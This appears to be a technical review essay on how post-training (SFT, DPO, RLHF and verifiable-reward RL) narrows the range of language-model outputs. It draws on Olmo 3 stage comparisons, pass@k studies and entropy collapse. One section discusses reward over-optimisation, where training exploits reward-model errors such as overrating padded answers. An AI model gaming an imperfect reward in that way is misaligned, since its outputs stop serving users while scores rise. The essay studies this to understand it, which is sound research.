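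GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that the usual intuition about reverse and forward KL does not carry over to language models. That intuition comes from cases in which the model is too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two separate peaks. The curve sits on one peak under reverse KL and stretches across both under forward KL. A model flexible enough to reproduce both peaks can reduce either divergence to zero, and the best solution is the same for both. If a flexible model still ends up narrow, the target itself must be narrow.

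Changing the direction of the penalty also changes the target. With a forward penalty, KL( π₀ ‖ π ), the best achievable model is

π(y | x) = β · π₀(y | x) / ( Λ − r(x, y) )

where Λ is a number larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses with equal rewards again keep their reference odds exactly. For the 60:40 preference with equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, this formula gives a split of about 89:11. That is wider than the 98:2 under the usual penalty, though still a long way from 60:40, and the same β does not mean the same strength in the two formulas.

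The derivation by Li and colleagues partly supports this reply. They treat ordinary reward maximisation as the limit of an objective with a bonus for unpredictability, as the bonus shrinks to zero. In that limit, they say, the target is the single highest-reward response, and a model that matched it under forward KL would be just as narrow. Their method changes both the target and how the model is matched to it, and it uses squared error instead of forward KL to keep training stable, so we cannot conclude from its results that the direction of the KL divergence caused the narrowing.

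The direction of the KL may still matter before the model reaches the target. A model that learns only from its own responses gets no signal from a good answer it never writes, however flexible it is. But Lambert cites evidence against a simple link between reverse KL and what a model loses in training. In one visual navigation experiment, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a changed version of the task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT, which minimises a forward KL, cut it to 1.3%. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the mode-seeking account, although the experiment measured retained skills rather than variety in answers.

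GX-Chen and colleagues have the stronger case about the best achievable model, because their conclusion follows from the formulas. It is an open question how much the direction matters before training reaches that model.

### Pushing further against an imperfect score

The exponential in π* magnifies the reward model's mistakes as well as raters' preferences. If the reward model overrates a padded answer by 0.5, then at β = 0.1 the answer's probability relative to the others is e^5, or about 150, times what it should be. The more strongly training optimises the reward, the more it favours responses whose scores are too high. This is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls.

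Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and trained smaller reward models on its labels. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declined, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). Later work found the same rise and fall with DPO.

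Aouad and colleagues set out to find how far training can safely go with a given amount of preference data. In their simplified model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average improvement over the starting model is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The possible improvement over the reference model depends on three quantities: K, the KL divergence from that model that developers allow; M, the number of comparisons; and p, the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The improvement grows with K until K reaches roughly the natural logarithm of pM. Beyond that point, moving further from the reference model cannot raise the ceiling on improvement, and it risks exploiting errors in the reward model. The ceiling grows with the square root of the logarithm, so adding data raises it slowly. If pM is 1,000, the logarithm is about 6.9.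 Ten times as much data raises the logarithm to about 9.2, which raises the ceiling by only about 15%.

Raising the reward and narrowing the range of responses both increase K. A model that confines itself to a set of responses the reference model would produce once in 2,000 tries, and keeps their relative odds, has a divergence of ln 2,000, which is also about 7.6. Under the square-root law, doubling the reward gain takes four times the divergence, so each further improvement of the same size narrows the range more than the one before.

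To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Because a model supplied the labels, the test covers errors from limited data and small reward models, but not mistakes that human raters share. If people consistently overrate padding, a reward model trained on more of their comparisons will reproduce that error more precisely.

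An automatic check for a correct answer leaves much less room for this kind of error. Lambert reports that these verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation.

### Real training stops short of the optimum

As β approaches zero, π* puts all its probability on the responses with the highest score. Taken literally, the formulas therefore predict that many current models should be almost completely repetitive, because they are trained with a small KL penalty or none. Early RLHF on language models adjusted β automatically to keep the divergence near a chosen level. Lambert describes a later return to small fixed values, such as 0.05 in the open-source training code from the Allen Institute for AI. Many recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model.

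Training ends long before a model reaches that point. Lambert shows a run of about a million attempts in which OLMo 2 7B learned from verifiable rewards with no divergence penalty (β = 0). The reward climbed steadily, while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated without growing uncontrollably. Even without a penalty, learning from its own responses seems to limit how far a model moves from its starting point. Lambert cites research which found that this kind of training tends to reach the high-reward solutions closest to the original model. Stopping early also limits preference collapse, though Xiao and colleagues note that it cannot remove the bias, because training still has the same lopsided target.

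Random sampling during training also narrows the range of answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an ideal training step leaves the relative odds of correct answers unchanged when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong. Real steps use a limited sample of responses, so each one shifts the odds a little at random. These shifts may average out to zero, but they still reduce diversity on average. Suppose a model divides its answers 50:50, and a training step is equally likely to shift it to 60:40 or 40:60. The average split is still 50:50, but either shift lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.673. The next step starts from the new split, so the losses can build up.

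Huang and colleagues illustrated this by training a model on its own samples with the same reward for every response, which left it nothing to learn. Their theory predicts that entropy will fall on average, under a condition on how entropy changes along each step, though a single step can still raise it. They then penalised every response equally. The theory predicts a fall in this case too, through rare and unusually sharp drops, even though penalising common responses most often should spread the probability out. The experiment showed such drops.

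None of this determines how much range a particular model will lose. Karouzos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased differences in meaning on most tasks for Olmo 3's "Think" version. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO against a reward model, using prompts from real conversations. Its average reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8, but the number of distinct answers it gave to a test prompt hardly changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, with a standard error of about 0.25. Average embedding distance fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Qwen3-1.7B had already been through post-training, so it may have lost much of its range before this experiment.

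## At which stage is the range lost, and how much of the loss is wrong answers?

To find out when a model loses its range, researchers need copies from before and after each training stage, and they need to know what each stage involved. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), an influential early account, got the training method wrong. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version that followed instructions. Asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer, and it often gave a single next token more than 99% of the probability. Asked for a random number from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the replies became nonsense without first expressing different opinions.

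janus blamed RLHF, then added a correction: several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not use RLHF on this model. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on responses that people rated highly. Other researchers at Conjecture, the company where janus did the work, then tried similar prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 was gone, and across a handful of prompts the base model was not consistently more varied than the two trained versions.

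A few prompts about random numbers suggest that a supervised stage alone can cause mode collapse, but they can't rule out RLHF as a cause. Ratings still influenced text-davinci-002, because they determined which responses it learned to imitate.

### RLHF after human-written examples

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries (SFT), then applied RLHF with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the RLHF model, all at temperature 1.

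The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's in wording and embedding distance. The two models did not differ meaningfully on a score based on contradictions between summaries. Across different posts, the RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less varied.

Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model without further training. They drew 16 summaries from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward score. Across different posts, the selected summaries were at least as varied as ordinary SFT summaries in wording and embedding distance. The reward model's preferences alone therefore can't explain why the RLHF model wrote more uniformly about different posts.

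Raising the KL penalty reduced both the quality and the variety of the summaries. A higher penalty should have kept the RLHF model closer to the more varied SFT model, as the formula for the best achievable model predicts, but a real training run may end far from that best model. Kirk and colleagues did not find the cause.

For general instructions, they ran only initial tests and saw no meaningful differences in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspect this is because the diversity measures suit short texts and the RLHF model gave longer responses. The training data may also explain it. The SFT model for this task was trained on responses from a single model, text-davinci-003, while the summarisation model was trained on summaries by many Reddit users. If imitating one source had already made the instruction model's outputs less varied, RLHF would have had less variety left to remove.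 The experiment can't test this because it doesn't compare diversity before and after SFT.

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured each step of a controlled pipeline. They found that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities and on how much its complete outputs vary. Karouzos and colleagues cite this work as attributing the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step.

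Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) show in *Predicting vs. Acting* that a model's responses can vary in their short word sequences and still repeat long passages. They drew 100 responses to each of 80 prompts and adjusted the sampling so that base and RLHF models used similarly varied short word sequences. On average, the most common ten-token sequence still appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's responses to a prompt. The wording varied between the repeated passages. The study compared base models only with final models, so its results can't show which stage produced the repetition.

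### Three routes from one base model

The most detailed evidence about stages comes from Olmo 3, whose developers released its training data and copies from every stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. All the versions come from one base model, through three lines of training:

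- Think models learned from about 2.3 million worked examples by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- Instruct models learned from about 2.2 million examples without visible reasoning, from a wider range of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. They then went through the same kinds of stages.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

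The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's average embedding distance between responses to the same prompt.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Instruct row, SFT started from the Think SFT model, not the base model. Variety fell to 38% of the base level after Think SFT, rose to 62% after Instruct SFT on the broader examples, and then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning. The second round of SFT therefore restored more than a third of the variety that the first had removed.

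The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Instruct's DPO stage removed 63% of the base model's variety on CRUXEval, which asks what a program will output, and 53% on news summaries. It removed much less on prompts with many good answers: 9% for stories, 11% for PRISM's contested questions, 15% for Alpaca's general instructions, and 2% for WildBench's user requests. On the GSM8K math problems, DPO increased variety by 21%, but reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

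DPO removed 23 of the 62 points remaining in the Instruct model (37%) and 4 of the 38 remaining in the Think model (11%). Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the Think model having little variety left to lose. Differences in the preference data may also explain part of it, since Instruct's data included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models.

RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but also many of its weaknesses. Its versions scored 50% to 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Most of the rewards had nothing to do with writing, and its stories were about as good as the base model's. We therefore can't conclude from RL-Zero's variety that reinforcement learning would preserve variety in a model that it changed more.

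Sampling settings had a modest effect on the base model's average distance, which was 0.32 at the settings the study used for every model and 0.37 at the base model's recommended settings. Using the higher figure as the baseline would make the measured losses larger.

### What two teachers can pass on

SFT lowers the average of −log π(y | x) over the example responses, which is lowest when the model gives each response a probability equal to its share of the examples. Suppose two teachers write the examples for a prompt and each always answers in one way. A model that matched their examples exactly would have an effective number of responses of at most 2, even if the base model had 20. Most prompts have few examples, so the model learns the teachers' habits and applies them to new prompts.

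Karouzos and colleagues argue that this explains the steep loss in Think. The Think SFT model was less varied than the Instruct SFT model on 12 of the 15 tasks. It was about equally varied on one set of programming problems, and more varied on WildBench and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The two models' training examples differed in content and format as well as in the number of teachers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having only two teachers.

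Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested the effect of the number of sources more directly and found that fine-tuning on text from several models can preserve more of the output range. SFT also doesn't always narrow a model's range. Skobelev and colleagues found that it can raise or lower diversity towards the target, depending on the model and the data.

Training on narrow examples can also make a model lose alternative ways to solve a problem. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) reports that SFT on reasoning tasks raised the chance of success in one attempt but quickly lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. This loss began before any reward was used, and later reinforcement learning did not reverse it.

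### Does the reasoning make the answers alike?

Reasoning before answering might itself lead the Think models to the same answer each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block, so the model answered directly. They removed the reasoning text from all other Think outputs before measuring diversity, so both sets of figures cover only final answers.

When the final Think model skipped its reasoning, its variety stayed about the same or fell further on 12 of the 15 tasks. Stories showed the largest rise among these tasks, from 0.20 to 0.25, still less than half of the base model's 0.54. For these 12 tasks, the narrow range is therefore in the weights. Skipping the reasoning also lowered accuracy, by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by about 30 on harder mathematics and one of the programming tests.

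The paper concludes that variety did not recover on any task, but its detailed results show large increases on all three summarisation tasks. For Reddit posts, the distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse. An LLM judge preferred them to the reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%. Some of the extra variety therefore probably came from bad summaries, but the results don't show how much.

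### Removing errors and removing alternatives

On six tasks with automatic checks, Karouzos and colleagues measured the embedding distance among all 16 responses and among only the correct ones. If the distance among correct responses falls about as much as the distance among all responses, training has narrowed the range of good answers. If it barely falls, most of the lost variety was wrong answers.

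The table applies this to the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall among correct responses by the fall among all responses.

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Narrowing among correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
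| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

In their summary, Karouzos and colleagues give similar shares for most tasks: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and less than 10% for HumanEval. But they report 38% for MBPP. Since 38% and 62% add up to 100%, they may have swapped the two components for that task.

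A separate measure of program structure supports the higher figure. The average structural difference between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct. On HumanEval it stayed at 0.59, so on those problems training seems to have removed errors and left the range of working programs largely intact.

The split is still approximate. A problem counts towards the second calculation only if a model solved it at least twice, and the base model solved fewer problems. Its correct answers therefore come more often from easy problems, which may have fewer different solutions. This could make the base model's correct answers look less varied than they would on the full set, and understate the narrowing.

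Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both sides of the earlier argument are partly right. Lake and colleagues had attributed most of the apparent loss to removing bad answers and combining good ones. Removing errors explains nearly all the loss on HumanEval but little of it on IFEval, where many different responses can satisfy the same instructions.

### What the lost variety was worth

Variety among attempts is useful in mathematics because a system can draw 16 answers and submit the most common one, a method called majority voting. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. The Think model had little room to improve, since its single answers were already 93% accurate, well above the base model's accuracy with voting.

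Comparing models with equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% of single answers right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. But voting lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to attract popular misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

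No automatic check can separate good stories from bad, so Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare each model's stories with the base model's. The final Think and Instruct models each won 97.3% of the comparisons, although their effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. For someone who wants one story, this is a clear improvement. But the judge compared stories in pairs, so the win rate doesn't reflect how often a model's 16 stories repeat the same plot. The base model is also easy to beat, because it doesn't reliably answer a prompt.

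Most of the gain in judged quality came from SFT, the imitation stage, as did most of the loss of variety. After SFT alone, the Instruct model won 93% of the comparisons. DPO and reinforcement learning then added about four points and removed 27% of the variety that SFT had left.

### Following Elias back to the training data

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced one recurring kind of story to its possible sources. They collected 20,000 stories by giving simple requests such as "Write a story" to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model and three small commercial models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5). Much of the repetition came from 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "librarian". At least one of the 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51%, and Claude titled 56% of its stories "The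 Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

These words are rare in published fiction. "Elias" appeared about 2,400 times per million words in the models' stories but 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels. It was also rare in Olmo 3's pre-training data. It was more common in the fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data, at 53 times per million words, but still far less common than in the models' stories.

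Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in that post-training data, and only 3,053 of them contained any of the 11 words. The share rose with each stage, from 3.0% of the stories used for SFT to 8.0% of the preferred stories used for DPO and 10.9% of the stories used for reinforcement learning. They conclude that frequency in the training data can't explain why the pattern dominates. They speculate that training steers models away from the many other stories that contain copyrighted characters or adult content, which leaves Elias as a safe choice.

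However, frequency among all stories may be the wrong comparison. Much of the SFT fiction came from real users' requests, and dominant topics included fan fiction about cartoons, games and Japanese media. A request for a story about a particular cartoon character gives a model little evidence of which name to use when the user specifies nothing. If the 11 words were common in the small group of stories that answered open requests, a model could produce them often through imitation alone. Hamilton and Mimno do not report how common the words were in that group.

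The rise from SFT to DPO data doesn't prove that preferences favoured lighthouses either. The count covers only the preferred stories, and if lighthouses were equally common among the rejected ones, DPO would do little to promote them. Running the same prompts on the model from each stage would show when Elias became common.

Another study of fiction does point to preferences. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) measured how stories open and how their emotional tone develops. Both became less varied even under training methods meant to preserve diversity, and a preliminary analysis traced this to implicit preferences that training had amplified.

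### Do other models lose range at the same stages?

The Olmo 3 results come from one model family at one fairly small size, 7 billion parameters. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that SFT reduces variety more in larger models, so the loss may be greater in the largest models than these results suggest.

Khoriaty and colleagues measured diversity in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the same family, on prompts chosen so that responses were of similar length across training stages. Diversity fell at each stage, from SFT through DPO to reinforcement learning. This matches the Instruct line of Olmo 3, but in the Think line diversity recovered slightly during reinforcement learning.

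Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the loss of range to DPO rather than SFT. Liu drew ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and grouped them by shared word pairs. In Zephyr, a model built from Mistral 7B, all ten answers fell into one group for 0% of questions before post-training, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. This measure records only complete collapse, so if SFT reduced ten groups to two and DPO reduced two to one, the whole loss would appear to come from DPO.

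Liu's results also show how much the training recipe matters. The rate of complete collapse was 0.5% for a Tülu 3 model after DPO and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, it was 1.0% in the base model and 28.5% after post-training. No single stage can account for differences this large if developers use different data at every stage.

### How much of the loss comes from ratings?

In Olmo 3, DPO accounts for about 6% of the Think line's net loss of range and 35% of the Instruct line's. Instruct's figure falls to about 14% on the four sets of open-ended prompts (stories, contested questions, general instructions and WildBench requests). These figures make imitation during SFT a larger cause than DPO, although DPO's share would grow if SFT used broader examples and left more range for DPO to remove.

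Even these shares do not measure human taste, because much of Olmo 3's preference data came from Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's response with a weaker model's and labels the stronger model's as better. GPT models judged some of the other pairs, and Karouzos and colleagues mention no human raters. The clearest evidence that human ratings narrow a model's outputs is still Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment, where people made the comparisons and the SFT examples came from many writers.

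Ratings can also affect a model through the examples it imitates, as they did with text-davinci-002. The final round of DeepSeek-R1's training used reward models, and OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4, so models that imitated either teacher may have picked up effects of its preference training. Some of the loss that Karouzos and colleagues measured at SFT may therefore come from ratings of another model's responses.

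## Does training on checkable problems narrow the solutions a model can find?

Training with verifiable rewards needs no raters, because a program checks each answer. A narrow output range can do harm even when only one answer is right, because a hard problem often has several possible methods, and the one that works on most problems may fail on others. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

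### A group of attempts and a check

Training with GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the experiments below, starts with a problem whose answer the developers know. The model writes a group of attempts, commonly 8 or 16. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The version of GRPO in *Beyond Mode Collapse* then compares each attempt with its group:

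advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much a single update can change the probabilities. The updated model then generates the next group of attempts.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +2.65. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced when it occurs. When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time.

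### What pass@k measures

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of pass@k over its problems. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 50%. A second model solves every problem with probability 0.1 on each attempt, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is about 99.9%. The second model overtakes the first at seven attempts.

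The first model is better for someone who asks once, while the second is better when a program can pick out the one good attempt, as software tests can for code. Pass@k doesn't count different solutions, so a model that always finds the same proof scores as well as one that finds ten different proofs. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore defines collapse among correct solutions separately, as a fall in the effective number of distinct valid methods.

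### Base models that catch up

The dispute began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained using GRPO. They also tested models on code and on questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

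The same thing happened within a single training run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues also found that training a 7B model increased both the number of Minerva problems it solved nearly every time and the number it never solved.

They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Part of the evidence is that, on two competition problems, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own most typical ones. This is weak support, because perplexity, which they used to measure predictability, is based on an average over all the tokens. If a 1,000-token solution depended on one step that the base model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing, that step would raise the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4%.

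A comparison with distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's worked solutions, is more convincing. A 7B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. So further training doesn't have to reduce pass@k if it supplies solutions the model would not have written itself.

### Could the base models be guessing?

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

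Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for five of the six clear cases on the 2024 AIME. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the code results, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. A small DeepSeek model judged the reasoning several times, and the trained model kept high scores even when every judgement had to be favourable. This supports the view that training improves reasoning as well as answers. But the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The judge may also have accepted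 tidy solutions in a familiar style more readily, and the manual check covered only a few dozen problems. It is therefore still unclear how much guessing inflates a base model's pass@k.

### Which crossings survive a better test?

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) retested nine public models trained with verifiable rewards, including four SimpleRL-Zoo models from the original dispute. To confirm a crossing, Yang required statistical evidence of both an early lead and a later deficit. Only one model met that standard, and only narrowly. None did after correction for the number of tests. But the tests had little power, so these results aren't evidence that the crossings were false. For ProRL-1.5B, for example, a test on 1,000 problems had only a 21% chance of detecting the estimated deficit.

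The limit on response length also changed the result. Base models tend to write longer solutions, and a solution that hits the limit counts as wrong. One model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, showed no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of the base model's responses and 12% of the trained model's.

Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed those in DeepScaleR's training set, and allowed about 32,000 tokens per response. The table gives each trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

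| Trained model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Supported crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The two smaller models do show losses, but these are much smaller than the gains with one attempt. The two larger models show no clear loss, although their training recipes also differ from those of the smaller models.

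### A few problems with a fixed wrong answer

Yang's results also show where the deficit comes from. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On average, training helped with hard problems, but it made the model much worse at a small minority of them.

ProRL failed in all 128 attempts on 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once. Judging from the overall deficit, it also solved 11 that the base model had missed. Some of these changes are luck, since a problem with a success rate of one in 128 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. But Yang followed up on 22 problems that ProRL had lost in an earlier test and found that 13 were still unsolved after 4,352 attempts.

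Length limits and formatting did not cause these failures. On the lost problems from the set of 1,060, more than half of the trained models' responses gave the same wrong answer, and about half the time that answer was also the base model's most common mistake. On nine persistently lost problems, ProRL reached the right answer only 17% of the time, even when Yang supplied the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

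To isolate the effect of the training method, Yang trained copies of one small base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, either with GRPO or by imitating reference solutions. The base model produced an average of 18.2 distinct final answers per problem, the imitation version 8.6, and the four GRPO versions about 4. On 3,000 new problems, the GRPO versions began to solve fewer problems than the base model at about 200 attempts per problem. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer than the base model, while the imitation version solved 24 more. Each GRPO version's deficit at 4,096 attempts is within the margin of error, but one version's earlier drop below the base model was statistically supported. That version's solve rate was 23 percentage points higher than the base model's at one attempt and about half a point lower at 4,096.

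### Why a gain might require a loss

A theorem in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) shows when such losses are unavoidable. It applies to a model that chooses from a fixed set of strategies across many problems. If each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, every change that raises pass@1 must make at least one problem harder for the model to solve.

Suppose 70% of problems can be solved only with algebra and 30% only with geometry, and that the right method always works. A base model that picks each method half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. If training makes it choose algebra 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 66%, but pass@10 falls to about 90%.

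The result depends on how specialised the strategies are. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, concentrating on it doesn't reduce performance on any of them. The paper also concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but much of this follows from its assumption that the strategies and their success rates are fixed. A real model might learn a new strategy or get better at an old one, and the theorem doesn't cover either case.

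### New problems solved, old ones lost

Defenders of reinforcement learning argue that the early experiments stopped too soon. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the original ProRL work as evidence that longer training can produce behaviour that extensive sampling of the base model does not. Yang's 11 newly solved problems fit that claim, even though the same model lost the ability to solve three times as many.

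In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Early in training, the model became able to solve some test problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but as training continued, it lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

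Some of these changes may be luck, as in Yang's counts. A second experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing total scores. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. They changed the reward rule so that a group of failures still produced a signal, which pushed the model away from the attempts it had just made. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The decline in ordinary training therefore seems to come largely from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

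Larger models may gain more before the decline begins. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. After 3,600 steps, the model scored 89% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 72% for a model a tenth of its size after 5,200 steps. Tang and colleagues interpret the early phase as discovery and the later one as sharpening, but they still regard knowledge from pre-training as a firm upper limit.

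Some of that early rise could reflect a model learning to finish its answer in the required format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the gain from short training runs to formatting and reports a modest improvement in reasoning when training continues. In the same paper, a 1.5B model's single most likely answer to 29 GSM8K problems was correct only after reinforcement learning, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

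But GSM8K is easy by current standards, and the result may not hold for problems where the base model almost never succeeds. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on one AIME problem in which the model earned a growing reward for each correct step as well as for the answer. Its success rate rose above 90%. A more informative reward can therefore help a model improve when final-answer rewards no longer do. However, someone has to know which steps are correct, and success on one training problem is little evidence of success on others.

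*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests a compromise that fits most of these results: reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a model's choices on problems it already solves, but may produce new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it.

### Entropy collapse

During this training, a model's next-token probabilities usually become more concentrated, so their entropy falls. A severe fall, which researchers call "entropy collapse", can stop learning, because a model that always makes the same attempt can't find a better one.

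*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* fits the relation between performance R and entropy H with the formula

R = −a · e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. As entropy falls towards zero, performance approaches a ceiling of b − a. In a summary of the experiments, which covered 11 models and used no KL penalty, the blogger leonericsson (2025) reports that entropy had fallen by 73% after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training. By then the models had made 76% of their eventual gains.

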